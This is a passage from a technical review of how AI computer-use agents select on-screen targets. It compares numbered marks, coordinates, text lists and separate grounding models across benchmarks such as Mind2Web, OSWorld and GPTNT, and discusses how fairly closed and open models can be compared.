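The human results show how often GPT-4V's description was good enough to act on. On the cross-task part, GPT-4V reached about a third of that rate with marks (20.3 / 61.9) and a little under two thirds with text choices. Both methods used the same 50 candidates, so the ranking model's omissions can't explain why marks did much worse. GPT-4V had more trouble matching its description to a numbered box than to a line of text.

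Zheng and colleagues then examined 100 cases in which GPT-4V had described the right action but chosen the wrong element from the marked image. In 54% of them, the target had no box or label, and GPT-4V made up a number, although the prompt had told it to answer "NA" in that situation and not to invent anything. In the other 46%, GPT-4V had found the right box but gave the wrong label, often a neighboring element's.

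When the target's mark is missing, neither an invented number nor "NA" will click the target, but "NA" lets the agent look elsewhere. With 50 candidates in groups of 17, the target can be in only one of three groups, so "NA" is the right answer for the other two. If GPT-4V invents a number for one of those, the agent may never get to the group that contains the target. On a live page, an invented number may also belong to another element. The harness will then click that element, because it can reject only numbers that aren't on its list.

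Changing the labels helped somewhat. Step success ranged from 17.2% with single letters at the bottom left of each box to 24.3% with numbers in the same place. Moving the numbers to the bottom center lowered it to 21.8%.

Text descriptions seem to help more. When Lu and colleagues ran GPT-4V on Mind2Web with OmniParser's marks and descriptions, step success was 39.4% on the cross-task part, 36.5% on cross-website and 42.0% on cross-domain. These scores are 18 to 23 points above SeeAct's with marks and close to its scores with text choices. The two experiments used different boxes and different numbers of tasks, so the descriptions may not explain the whole difference. But adding descriptions raised accuracy by a similar amount in the test of 112 tasks.

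Text can also be ambiguous, because web pages often contain elements with identical text. Zheng and colleagues show a page with several "Schedule" buttons that have identical HTML, and they found that GPT-4V tended to pick the first option that seemed to fit. A marked screenshot shows which "Schedule" button belongs to which entry, so combining the screenshot with a text list covers cases that either would miss alone.

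Later models make these mistakes less often. In the GPTNT test of short instructions, even the best of the three closed models chose the wrong mark about one time in six. That test took place inside a video game, so error rates on ordinary software may differ.

Tang and colleagues' Realtime-Bench, which tests agents on constantly changing games and websites, gives indirect evidence about even newer models. They had GPT-6 Astra review the failed runs and assign each a main cause. Of the 2,326 failures it could label, 15.8% were errors in carrying out an action on the screen. That category includes wrong targets, wrong keys, badly formatted actions and typing into the wrong field, so wrongly chosen marks account for only part of it. Most of the other failures came from poor timing, flawed reasoning or running out of time.

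### Crowded screens and small labels

A spreadsheet window that shows 30 rows and 15 columns has 450 cells. If each cell gets a mark, the model has to find one number among hundreds, and each label covers part of a cell whose contents the model may need to read. Leaving the cells unmarked makes the screenshot cleaner, but then the agent can't click them.

GPT-4V's falling accuracy in the test of 112 tasks suggests that crowding makes labels harder to match even when every target has one. Crowded screens may also be harder for other reasons, such as having more icons that look alike.

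In *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?*, Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models puzzles that require drawing a path through a grid of symbols, and varied only the overlay printed on the board. Overlays usually helped, sometimes a lot. Qwen 3.5 27B solved 40.0% of the puzzles with coordinates printed in every cell, compared with 8.2% on the plain board. Two weaker models solved fewer than 1% with any overlay, which suggests that marks do little for a model that can't solve the underlying problem.

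In a separate test, the models only had to report which symbol was in each cell. Qwen 3.5 397B identified 87.3% of the symbols on the plain board and 98.1% with coordinates in every cell. But its accuracy fell below that 87.3% when the overlay had row and column numbers along the edges and labels for the start and exit. The smaller Qwen 3.5 27B also got worse with numbers along the edges. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that overlays can add clutter or make an image look unfamiliar to a model. The amount of clutter can't fully explain the results, because the larger model improved with the overlay that had the most numbers and got worse with a sparser one. Evaluators therefore have to test an overlay on the model being evaluated.

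The arrangement of windows also affects success. Xie and colleagues took 28 OSWorld tasks on which GPT-4V did fairly well with marks, succeeding 50.79% of the time. They moved the application's window, shrank it to its minimum size, or opened unrelated programs and maximized them. Success dropped by 60% to 80%. The agent could sometimes switch to the right window, but it failed to maximize it and got stuck on other things. A small or covered window hides elements that would otherwise have marks, which may have caused some of the drop. Xie and colleagues didn't repeat the test without marks, so a GPT-4V agent that used coordinates might have done just as badly.

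Low resolution is a problem when it makes the labels illegible. A digit 15 pixels tall on a 1920 by 1080 screen is 6 pixels tall when the harness shrinks the picture to 768 by 432, and 3 pixels tall at 384 by 216. This may be why, in Xie and colleagues' resolution test, GPT-4V with marks did best at 768 by 432 and noticeably worse at 384 by 216.

Tang and colleagues send every screenshot at 768 by 432 pixels to make the models respond faster. They cite Xie and colleagues and Kaesberg and colleagues as evidence that marks preserve grounding when images shrink. This evidence is weak because Xie and colleagues tested one model from 2023 on about 37 tasks, and Kaesberg and colleagues used puzzle boards. Shrinking the screenshot first and then drawing the labels at a readable size would be safer, though larger labels cover more of a small picture.

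### Actions that need a point

A mark identifies an element, and the harness normally clicks the element's center. That works for a button but not for a slider that the user wants at 75%, because a click in the middle sets it to 50%. Selecting three words in a paragraph has the same problem, because the selection has to start and end between particular letters and the whole paragraph may have only one box. A drawing canvas may also have only one box, however many lines the user wants to draw. In ComponentBench, agents did far worse at dragging with marks than with coordinates.

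Realtime-Bench needs such actions for its games, so Tang and colleagues extended the marks. Their harness has two kinds:

- **Point marks**, such as P4, stand for one exact point, such as where to click a button.
- **Region marks**, such as R3, stand for an area. The model adds a position inside it, with both coordinates running from 0 to 1000. R3@0,0 is the region's top left corner and R3@1000,1000 its bottom right.

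Suppose R3 is a slider that spans *x* = 600 to 1000 and *y* = 500 to 520 on the screen. To set it to 75%, the model writes R3@750,500. The harness computes *x* = 600 + 0.75 × 400 = 900 and *y* = 500 + 0.5 × 20 = 510, and clicks there.

Local coordinates reduce the effect of imprecise pointing. A horizontal error of 20 units is 8 pixels on this slider, but 38 pixels on a 0 to 1000 grid covering a 1920-pixel-wide screen. The advantage shrinks as the region grows, and almost disappears for a canvas that fills the screen. The model also has to judge positions inside the region, which is the kind of task that marks were supposed to remove.

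A drag can start at one mark and end at another, or start and end inside the same region, which is enough to select a few words. For a gesture that has to respond to a changing screen, the model can press the mouse button, move the pointer over several turns and then release it. If no mark fits, the model can give screenshot coordinates instead, and a drag can use a mark for one end and coordinates for the other. The screenshots are reduced from the desktop's 1920 by 1080 pixels to 768 by 432, so an error of one pixel in the screenshot becomes 2.5 pixels on the desktop.

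This design removes the hard limit that missing marks impose, since the model can always fall back on coordinates. However, a model that locates targets poorly will still fail on those that need coordinates. Tang and colleagues didn't compare the design with marks alone or coordinates alone, so it's unclear how much it improves success.

### Missing, wrong and outdated page data

Marks generated from a web page's DOM can only cover elements the DOM lists. *CUA-Suite* (2026), a collection of human demonstrations on desktop software, notes that DOM trees often miss custom-drawn controls and those on a canvas, an area of a page where a program draws its own graphics. If a page draws a whole diagram editor on a canvas, the DOM may list one large rectangle and none of the shapes or handles inside it.

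A detector that works from pixels still partly has this problem if it learned from DOM data, as OmniParser's did. Its training data had no boxes for controls that the DOM missed, so the detector may have learned to ignore similar controls. *CUA-Suite* offers human-checked boxes for all the interactive elements on a screen as better training data for such detectors.

*SCUBA* (Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which success depended on a mark that could easily have been missing. The benchmark has 300 tasks on Salesforce, a platform that companies use to manage customer records. In this task, the agent had to select "Case" in a list and press an arrow button to add it to a second list. Claude Sonnet 4, working from a plain screenshot, clicked (378, 693), on the word "Add" next to the button. Nothing happened, but the record of past actions now included the click. At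 the next step, the model treated "Case" as added and moved on to the next part of the task.

When the same model worked with marks, it only had to choose element 121, and it chose correctly. But the arrow button had a mark only because Dai and colleagues had made major changes to the parser that finds elements. The original parser came from Browser-Use, the open-source framework that also appeared in ComponentBench. It didn't detect the button, which made the task impossible with marks. The modified parser was meant to find all the interactive elements on Salesforce's pages, including those in embedded frames and in content from other sites. They say their agents would have done significantly worse without these changes.

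For this reason, Dai and colleagues write that marks are "not the ultimate solution". They expect similar gaps on other websites and consider it very hard to build one parser that works on all of them. Screenshots are easier to get reliably. The scores don't show which approach is better. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 34.67% of the tasks with marks and page text, and 27.00% with screenshots and coordinates. When the researchers added human demonstrations to the prompt, it completed 46.15% with marks and 47.69% with screenshots. The two agents also used different frameworks and different sets of actions, so the marks may not be the reason for the first gap.

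The people who recorded the demonstrations used the same numbered boxes as the agents and acted by giving element numbers. This was a good way to check coverage, because they would have noticed if a necessary button had no mark before any model ran into the problem. The check takes a lot of human work, but unlike a count of boxes, it tests whether a person can finish each task through the marked interface.

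Accessibility trees on the desktop have similar gaps, and an agent can't get the tree at all if it can only see another computer's screen. *Agent S* (Agashe, Han and colleagues, 2024) fills some of the gaps using the screenshot. Its agent numbers the elements in the tree, runs OCR on the screenshot, and adds any block of text that doesn't overlap enough with an existing element. The model then gets a plain screenshot and the extended list, and it refers to an element by its number. This recovers a missing button that says "Export", but not one that shows only an arrow. The success rate on OSWorld rose from 11.21% to 20.58%, but the agent also gained planning, web search and a memory of past tasks, so the OCR step probably explains only part of the improvement.

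Correct data can also go out of date before the click. In Realtime-Bench, GPT-6 Astra took about 4 seconds per decision at high reasoning effort, and Claude Fable 5.1 took 6.5 seconds. In that time, a moving object may have left its marked position, or someone else may have booked a cinema seat. Coordinates go out of date in the same way, but with marks a harness can look up the element again just before it clicks, if the page data still lists it.

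Unlike coordinates, mark numbers can refer to different things from one screenshot to the next. The model's history in Realtime-Bench holds up to 20 screenshots, each with its own numbering, so Tang and colleagues tell the model never to reuse a mark from an earlier screenshot. A harness could also enforce this by giving each screenshot a new range of numbers and rejecting any number from an old range, but the labels would be longer.

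## Is it fair to compare a closed model using marks with an open model using coordinates?

The comparison is fair only if it is treated as one between two complete systems, each a model with its interface. It can't show which model is better, because either the model or the interface could cause the gap. In a test from the bomb-defusal benchmark *GPTNT*, GPT-5.2 with marks scores 31 points higher than the open Qwen3.5 (27B) with coordinates. GPT-5.2's lead is only 3.6 points when both models use marks, and Qwen leads by 44.9 points when both use coordinates.

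### Where mixed comparisons come from

In the photograph test from the original work on marks, by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4V with marks scored 23 points higher than the open model LLaVA-1.5 with coordinates, but 38 points lower when both models wrote coordinates.

Readers can make the same mistake with the phone benchmark AndroidLab. GPT-4o with marks completed 35 more tasks than the open CogVLM2 trained on coordinates. But CogVLM2 completed 16 tasks when trained on marks, up from 8 with coordinates, so part of that gap came from the interface. In ComponentBench, the open UI-TARS-1.5-7B ran only with coordinates. It trails GPT-5 mini by 66 points when GPT-5 mini uses marks, and by 36 when both use coordinates. Guan and colleagues published both GPT-5 mini scores, so readers can compare the two models on coordinates alone.

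A table that collects AndroidWorld success rates from several papers can also easily mix interfaces by accident, because the benchmark doesn't require a particular one. Rawles and colleagues report a rate for GPT-4 Turbo choosing elements from the accessibility tree, while *HyMobileAgent* (2026) reports one for a phone agent that works from screenshots.

### The full results from GPTNT

*GPTNT* tested five models both with marks and with coordinates, using the same kind of instruction. In its localization test, a model gets a still image of the bomb and an instruction such as "Click the 3rd wire". With marks, the model answers with the letter on the right element. With coordinates, the image has no marks, and the answer is correct if the point falls anywhere on the element.

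Each cell below gives the percentage correct with marks, then the percentage with coordinates. The rows are the game's eleven kinds of puzzle.

| Puzzle | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5 27B (open) | InternVL 3.5 38B (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wires | 64.3 / 17.9 | 64.3 / 10.7 | 71.4 / 3.6 | 64.3 / 23.1 | 50.0 / 7.1 |
| Button | 100 / 90.9 | 100 / 90.9 | 100 / 27.3 | 100 / 100 | 95.5 / 90.9 |
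| Keypad | 71.7 / 73.6 | 98.1 / 92.5 | 81.1 / 1.9 | 73.6 / 65.1 | 71.7 / 52.9 |
| Simon Says | 100 / 90.5 | 100 / 90.5 | 100 / 4.8 | 100 / 78.9 | 66.7 / 38.1 |
| Who's On First | 77.8 / 87.0 | 53.7 / 96.3 | 68.5 / 1.9 | 70.4 / 88.5 | 22.2 / 52.8 |
| Memory | 95.5 / 40.9 | 100 / 86.4 | 95.5 / 4.5 | 100 / 72.7 | 18.2 / 0.0 |
| Maze | 100 / 11.4 | 100 / 68.6 | 100 / 2.9 | 100 / 12.5 | 100 / 0.0 |
| Morse Code | 100 / 53.1 | 100 / 84.4 | 96.9 / 0.0 | 96.9 / 70.0 | 65.6 / 21.9 |
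| Complicated Wires | 74.0 / 8.0 | 74.0 / 30.0 | 72.0 / 4.0 | 64.0 / 11.6 | 58.0 / 2.0 |
| Wire Sequence | 60.9 / 13.0 | 69.6 / 37.0 | 67.4 / 2.2 | 58.7 / 31.0 | 37.0 / 6.5 |
| Passwords | 76.5 / 20.6 | 97.1 / 82.4 | 64.7 / 0.0 | 58.8 / 6.2 | 23.5 / 11.8 |
| **Average** | 80.6 / 44.6 | 83.9 / 68.8 | 80.4 / 4.5 | 76.8 / 49.4 | 53.7 / 29.6 |

The paper's text gives Gemini's coordinate average as 68.6%, not 68.8%, which makes no difference here.

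From the averages, we can compare each closed model with Qwen3.5 in three ways. A positive number means that the closed model is ahead.

| Closed model | Closed with marks, Qwen with coordinates | Both with marks | Both with coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +31.2 | +3.8 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +34.5 | +7.1 | +19.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | +31.0 | +3.6 | −44.9 |

In the mixed comparison, the three closed models have similar leads of 31 to 35 points, but their results differ considerably in the other two columns. Gemini is ahead of Qwen with either interface, so its lead is real, although the mixed comparison exaggerates it. GPT-5.2 is far behind Qwen with coordinates, and its lead with marks is small enough to be due to chance.

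*GPTNT* itself doesn't make the mixed comparison. It gave every model marks in the main game and ran the coordinate test separately.

### Splitting the gap

Write *S*(model, interface) for a score. The mixed gap between a closed model *C* with marks and an open model *O* with coordinates can be split into two parts:

*S*(*C*, marks) − *S*(*O*, coordinates) = [*S*(*C*, marks) − *S*(*O*, marks)] + [*S*(*O*, marks) − *S*(*O*, coordinates)]

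The first bracket is the difference between the models when both use marks, and the second is the open model's gain from using marks instead of coordinates. For GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, this gives 31.0 = 3.6 + 27.4, so almost nine tenths of the gap would disappear if Qwen3.5 also used marks.

Another way to split the gap starts with both models on coordinates. This gives −44.9 + 75.9, where −44.9 is the "model" part and 75.9 is GPT-5.2's gain from marks. Both calculations are correct, but they give the "model" part opposite signs because marks raise GPT-5.2's score by 48.5 points more than Qwen's. Since the gain from marks differs between models, subtracting a fixed number of points can't make the comparison fair.

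### How far to trust the example

GPT-5.2's 4.5% is the weakest number in the table. Gemini's misses with coordinates are concentrated on the three wire puzzles, where the targets are thin, as slightly imprecise aim would produce. GPT-5.2 also missed large targets, which looks more like a misread coordinate convention than poor aim. It scored 4.8% on the colored buttons of Simon Says, where Claude and Gemini both scored 90.5%. On a puzzle with one big button, it scored 27.3%, while InternVL hit the button 90.9% of the time.

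According to the paper's appendix, the localization test used the coordinate format each model supports. But the coordinate prompts printed there are for the game, and they ask for pixels, so it is unclear which format GPT-5.2 had to use in the localization test. If a better setup raised GPT-5.2's coordinate score to Claude's 44.6%, Qwen's lead over it with coordinates would shrink from 44.9 points to 4.8. The case against the mixed comparison would hardly change, because that comparison doesn't use GPT-5.2's coordinate score.

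Qwen's 49.4% may be slightly too high. Its percentages for several puzzles don't fit the number of instructions that the other models' percentages imply, so the researchers may have left some of its replies out of the count. Counting those replies as misses would lower its average to roughly 45%.

The marks in this test were also much better than those on an ordinary screen. The game supplied the exact outline of every element a player could currently click, so no target lacked a mark. In several puzzles, the researchers colored each mark to match its wire or button, which could help a model follow an instruction to click the green button. Marks based on an accessibility tree or a detector would probably miss some targets, which would lower the scores.

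The comparison was uneven in other ways too. The researchers turned extended reasoning off, or to its minimum, because models were using more than 4,000 tokens per turn on it, which took about a minute. They chose mid-sized closed models and open models that would fit on two graphics processors, and they think the open models' weaker results in the game most likely reflect their smaller size. In the game, Qwen also received images of 448 by 448 pixels, while the closed models received 640 by 480. Qwen could have handled the larger images, but the researchers wanted to keep the two open models comparable. If the localization test used the same sizes, Qwen's images had about a third fewer pixels than the closed models' in both conditions.

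### Arguments for letting interfaces differ

The best argument for marks is that bad clicking can hide a model's other abilities. *GPTNT* gives this reason for using them, and its results support it. Two copies of GPT-5.2 playing together solved 38.2% of single-puzzle bombs when the clock stopped while the models thought. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better, with 39.1%. If GPT-5.2 had been limited to coordinates and really hit only 4.5% of its targets, it could hardly have pressed anything, and its score would not have measured how well it described a puzzle, remembered earlier steps or followed its partner's instructions.

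Gemini was the best of the five at choosing marks in that game, yet it solved only 20.9% of the bombs, so skill at choosing marks does not explain the differences between the closed models. The marks made clicking easier, and the remaining difficulty came from the abilities the researchers wanted to study.

But this argument supports giving marks to every model, as the researchers did, not just to the closed ones. Poor pointing can also hide how well an open model plans. Qwen3.5, for example, missed about half of its targets with coordinates.

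One argument for mixed interfaces is that each model should use the interface that suits it best. If a closed model needs marks and an open one has learned to give coordinates, testing both through the same interface will underestimate at least one of them. This argument fits METR's aim of measuring what a model could do with a plausible amount of further work.

An evaluator has to find out which interface works best for each model, and whether a model is open or closed doesn't reliably predict this. GPT-5.4, a closed model, scored 6.8 points lower with marks than with coordinates in ComponentBench, while Qwen3.5, an open model, scored 27.4 points higher with marks in the localization test. An evaluator who followed the usual rule of using marks for closed models and coordinates for open ones would have given both models the wrong interface.

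Comparing systems with different interfaces makes most sense when someone has to choose between two finished products. A company that wants to automate its website may not care whether success comes from the model or from the software that draws the marks. The better system is the one that completes more tasks at an acceptable cost. The comparison is useful as long as the marks will be just as good on the company's own pages. That is not a safe assumption, because Dai and colleagues had to make major changes to their parser before the marks covered Salesforce properly.

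### Arguments against

A model using marks has less to do than one using coordinates. With a plain screenshot, a model has to work out which parts of the screen respond to a click, choose one and give its position. With marks, the harness identifies the clickable parts and supplies their positions, leaving the model to choose one. In *GPTNT*, the model also learns from the prompt that it can't interact with an object that has no marker. A model using coordinates has to find out which objects respond by trying them, and in a game with a countdown, each failed click wastes time.

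Marks also make lucky guesses more likely. On a screen with six marks, a model that picks one at random is right one time in six. A random click on ScreenSpot-Pro hits the target about once in 1,400 attempts. A score of 20% would therefore be close to chance on the six-mark screen but far above chance on ScreenSpot-Pro.

The model using marks may also get information that the other model doesn't, such as the text lists in OSWorld and OmniParser. Even without a text list, the colored marks in *GPTNT* carried some information about the elements.

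Supporters of marks can reasonably argue that a web agent should use the list of elements the browser already has, and that withholding it tests a pointing skill the agent may never need. Evaluators can also limit the extra help, as Guan and colleagues did in ComponentBench by leaving the tree text out of the marks condition. That makes marks more comparable with coordinates, but the model still gets a list of possible targets and doesn't have to produce coordinates itself.

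Marks can also lower a model's score. In Who's On First, a puzzle with six buttons that each show a word, four of the five models did better with coordinates. Gemini scored 96.3% with coordinates and 53.7% with marks. The buttons are easy to identify by their words, and the added letters may have made it harder to connect each word with the right label. Comparing a model that uses marks with one that uses coordinates can therefore favor either model, so a reader can't correct the comparison by assuming that the closed model's score is somewhat too high.

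### Three fairer designs

An evaluator comparing models can give every model the same interface, give each model its native interface, or test every model with every interface.

**Giving every model the same interface** shows which model does best under particular conditions. *CutVerse*, a benchmark on video and audio editing, does this with coordinates. Every model gets screenshots without an accessibility tree and acts by writing short Python commands for the mouse and keyboard. The table gives the share of tasks completed. Core editing includes work on timelines, effects, sound and masks. The other tasks are simpler jobs such as importing and exporting files.

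| Model | All tasks | Core editing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.2% | 50.4% |
| EvoCUA-32B (open) | 51.6% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-32B (open) | 48.4% | 26.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B (open) | 44.1% | 22.2% |

Both closed models are well ahead of all three open ones without using marks, so a closed model's lead need not come from marks. The open models have only 7 to 32 billion parameters, so this doesn't show that closed models are better in general. Claude Opus 4.6 was also one of the two models that judged the results, which could have favored it. In a check of 300 runs, however, its judgments agreed with those of professional editors 99% of the time.

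Testing models with the same interface doesn't guarantee equal treatment. The evaluator still has to handle each model's coordinate convention, and the interface can suit one model much better than another, as it did for the two open models that swapped ranks in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

Marks can be especially unsuitable for an open model trained only to answer with coordinates on clean screenshots. With marks, the screenshot contains boxes and labels that were absent from its training, and it has to answer with a label instead of a point. It may mistake a label for part of the program, choose a label that isn't there, or give a point as it did in training, which the harness may reject. Any of these errors would lower its score even if it had identified the right element to click.

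Several results fit this explanation. LLaVA-1.5 could hardly interpret marks, and CogVLM2 completed almost no AndroidLab tasks with them until Xu and colleagues trained it to use them. In *GPTNT*, InternVL gave a nonexistent marker in 28.4% of its attempts to use part of a puzzle, compared with 11.4% for Qwen3.5 and at most 0.4% for the closed models. The open models also sometimes mistook a marker for part of the bomb and described its color or letter to their partner, despite instructions not to. Neither open model was trained only on coordinates, so the effect could be worse for a model that was.

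Testing each model through its **native interface** measures how well it does when used as its developer intended. This is usually the best choice for a specialized model such as UI-TARS, because failures caused by an unfamiliar format reveal little about the model. However, native setups can differ in more than how the model clicks. For example, one may include a command line or a text version of the page that the other lacks.

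Evaluators who wanted to test each model through its native interface once had a reason to mix marks and coordinates, because GPT-4V had no good way to point. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now all document clicking by coordinates, so a closed model given marks is usually not using its native interface. Some open models use more than coordinates. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) introduces a family of open models that operate desktop programs from screenshots. On websites, they also receive information from the page's DOM and can act on an element directly or give its coordinates.

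**Full crossing**, in which every model uses every interface, is the only one of the three designs that separates the effect of the model from the effect of the interface. If one model leads with every interface, readers can be fairly confident that it is better at those tasks. If the order changes between interfaces, as it does for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, which one is better depends on the interface.

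This design costs more. The full set of experiments in *GPTNT* cost about $3,000 in fees for closed models, even though nearly all of them used only marks. Running every game with coordinates as well would have roughly doubled that. The researchers crossed models and interfaces only in the localization test, where each item takes a single reply. That is a sensible compromise, but a test of single clicks can't show how the interface affects planning or recovery from mistakes. ComponentBench shows that crossing is also feasible for tasks that take several steps, if they are short enough to run many times.

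### Where open and closed models stand in late 2026

Closed models have most of the best published scores on OSWorld-Verified, a 361-task update of OSWorld. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), from Huawei's openJiuwen team, lists the top seven leaderboard entries alongside the team's own result. Every system had a limit of 100 steps.

| System | Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
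| openJiuwen (not on the leaderboard) | Claude Opus 5 | 93.5% |
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Not named | 90.2% |
| Anthropic's agent | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |
| Pointer Agent | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.6% |
| Anthropic's agent | Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% |
| Coasty CUA v1 | Not named | 82.8% |
| Pointer Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | Muse Spark 1.1 | 80.7% |

The openJiuwen agent clicks by giving pixel coordinates in a full-resolution screenshot of one window. It can also run shell commands and read or edit files, and these actions don't count toward the 100 steps. The paper's comparison gives each system's model and date but not its interface. Anthropic's two entries probably use coordinates too, because its computer use tool works with screenshot coordinates. The highest score on the list therefore comes from a closed model that uses coordinates, not marks.

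Claude Opus 5 appears twice on the leaderboard, with scores 10.1 points apart, which is more than the 9.5 points between the first and seventh entries. The openJiuwen harness checks what software and files are available before it starts, keeps track of unsaved work, and gives the model written rules about the programs and a new screenshot of the window after each successful click or keystroke. Its developers added most of the general rules in the prompt after seeing the agent fail, so some of the gain may come from fitting the harness to tasks like those in the benchmark. Even so, the difference is a good reason not to read the leaderboard as a ranking of models.

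The *NorthCUA Technical Report* claims the best results among open models on OSWorld-Verified. Its largest model, with 397 billion parameters, beats the much bigger Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3, and its 35-billion-parameter version also beats Kimi K3. All of these models work on the desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. No NorthCUA model is among the seven leaderboard entries. Kimi K3 was about level with GPT-6 Astra on 55 OSWorld tasks when Zhao and colleagues gave each model its best harness, so the gap between the strongest open and closed models may be smaller than it appears on the leaderboard.

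The results on AndroidWorld are less clear. *HyMobileAgent* reports 82.6% for its own phone agent, 80.2% for Gemini 3.1, 71.5% for ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro, 70.7% for GPT-5.4-Pro and 56.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. The agent uses a small model meant to run on the phone and works from the current screenshot and a written history of its earlier steps. Its lead over Gemini amounts to fewer than three of the benchmark's 116 tasks, which could easily be chance.

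The paper's summary of these results doesn't specify which interface the other models used. This makes Claude's score particularly hard to interpret, because it is 24 points below Gemini's, and the choice between marks and coordinates changed GPT-5 mini's score by more than 24 points in ComponentBench. The scores also aren't a clean comparison of open and closed models, since a small model isn't necessarily open.

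The same paper does test agents it identifies as open, using its own set of tasks on real phones. AutoGLM (9 billion parameters) completed 20.7% of the tasks, MAI-UI (8 billion) 12.3% and UI-Venus 1.5 9.7%, while Seed 2.0 Pro completed 44.7% and the paper's own agent 42%. The open agents were far behind, but they are also small, and the developers of a competing agent designed the test.

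## What other ways are there to let a model that points badly act on a screen?

A model that points badly can leave the pointing to another model, choose elements from a text list, search the screen piece by piece, or write code instead of clicking. An evaluator can also use a model that its maker trained to operate a computer, or have software search for a better harness. In three comparisons with GPT-4 or GPT-4o as the planner, text lists and a separate pointing model gave better results than marks.

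### A separate model for pointing

A grounding model turns a verbal description of a target into coordinates. Gou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do*, built an open one called UGround, which works with a closed model as follows:

1. The closed model gets the task and a plain screenshot, and describes its next action in words, such as "click the Save button in the top right corner".
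2. The harness sends the screenshot and the description to UGround and asks for the target's pixel coordinates.
3. UGround answers with a point, such as (1730, 52).
4. The harness clicks there.

The closed model describes the target in words and UGround finds its coordinates, so the target doesn't need a mark. UGround learned to do this from about 10 million elements in 1.3 million screenshots, mostly of web pages. The training descriptions identified elements by appearance, position or function, because a planner may use any of these.

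On ScreenSpot, which tests single clicks, UGround hit 73.3% of the targets and GPT-4o hit 18.3%. When GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, UGround scored 75.6%, compared with 73.0% for GPT-4V with OmniParser's marks. The advantage over marks was larger in agent tests. The table gives the percentage of elements chosen correctly for Mind2Web and the percentage of tasks completed for the other two tests. In the OSWorld test, *OS-Atlas* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4o plan each action, then replaced GPT-4o's coordinates with those from its own open grounding model.

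| Test and planner | Marks | Text | Grounding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, GPT-4 | 25.6 | 42.3 | 44.8 (UGround) |
| AndroidWorld, GPT-4 | 25.4 | 30.6 | 31.0 (UGround) |
| OSWorld, GPT-4o | 4.59 | 11.36 | 14.63 (OS-Atlas) |

The OSWorld gap between marks and the grounding model is about 37 tasks, too large to be due to chance. The AndroidWorld gap is only six or seven tasks. None of the comparisons is perfectly controlled. The Mind2Web score for marks comes from 30 tasks in each part of the dataset, while the other two scores come from the full test set. On OSWorld, the scores for marks and text come from Xie and colleagues, while the OS-Atlas team built its own agent. All three tests used planners from 2023 and 2024 that pointed badly, so they don't show that a grounding model would help a current planner.

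The benefit depends on the grounding model. With the same GPT-4 planner, SeeClick, an older model, chose 29.6% of the Mind2Web elements correctly, only 4 points more than with marks. Even UGround had no clear advantage over text on live websites. GPT-4 completed 23.1% of the tasks with UGround and 21.1% with text, while GPT-4o completed 19.2% with UGround and 22.1% with text.

Gou and colleagues also examined 60 failures from each of several test sets and found that the planner caused most of them. It often described the wrong element, and sometimes it described one that didn't exist or described one too vaguely for a person to find. On phones and desktops, UGround itself often missed icons whose meaning is specific to one app, such as the stylized dollar sign of the payment service Zelle.

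*Agent S2* (Agashe, Wong and colleagues, 2025) gives the planner a choice of three grounding tools. For most targets, the open model UI-TARS-72B-DPO turns a description into a point. To select text, the planner gives the first and last words of the passage, and an OCR program finds where they start and end. The planner can therefore select three words in a paragraph, which isn't possible with ordinary marks. For spreadsheets, the planner lists cells with their new values, and a program enters them without clicking.

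In *MMBench-GUI*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of pairing on 719 single-application tasks on Windows, macOS, Linux, Android and the web. The agents got only screenshots and had up to 50 steps. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on three of the platforms and across all five.

| Agent | Windows | Linux | Android | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 3.49 | 11.64 | 21.55 | 9.35 |
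| GPT-4o with UGround | 20.73 | 19.48 | 47.41 | 25.07 |
| GPT-4o with UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 26.21 | 22.85 | 42.24 | 26.60 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone | 15.86 | 29.82 | 31.58 | 23.02 |

(The paper's discussion quotes lower "success rates" for some of these agents, but those numbers come from the column for its efficiency measure.)

Wang and colleagues conclude that grounding is the main bottleneck. Adding UI-TARS to GPT-4o multiplied its success rate by 2.8, while replacing UI-TARS's own planning with GPT-4o's multiplied the rate by only 1.15. The 2.8-fold gain is good evidence that GPT-4o needed help with pointing. But the small gain from changing the planner shows only that GPT-4o planned these tasks little better than UI-TARS did, and on Linux the pair did worse than UI-TARS alone. A stronger planner could make a much bigger difference.

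### Text instead of pictures

A model that works from text names a listed element or calculates a point from its listed position, so it doesn't have to find anything in an image. Long lists may need several rounds of questions. Zheng and colleagues tested a web agent called MindAct, whose main model gets the same 50 preselected elements as SeeAct. MindAct's model chooses one of five elements at a time, or "None", and the elements it picks go into the next round until at most one is left. A single click can therefore take 13 questions, with ten in the first round, two in the second and one in the last.

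Text still works well with newer models. In ComponentBench, five of the six models did better with a screenshot and text from the accessibility tree than with marks or coordinates. But text requires access to the page or its accessibility tree, and Gou and colleagues cite a finding that a page's HTML can take up to ten times as many tokens as its screenshot. They also cite a 2024 survey of a million popular websites, which found accessibility errors, such as images without a text description, on 95.9% of the home pages. If a button shows only an icon and has no name in the code, the model may not be able to tell what it does.

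A better element list doesn't help much if the agent doesn't know how to do the task. Agashe and colleagues tested the original Agent S with GPT-4o on 65 OSWorld tasks. Adding its extended element list raised the number completed from seven to eight, as did giving the agent retrieved knowledge about how to do such tasks. Adding both raised it to 13.

### Zooming, grids and several attempts

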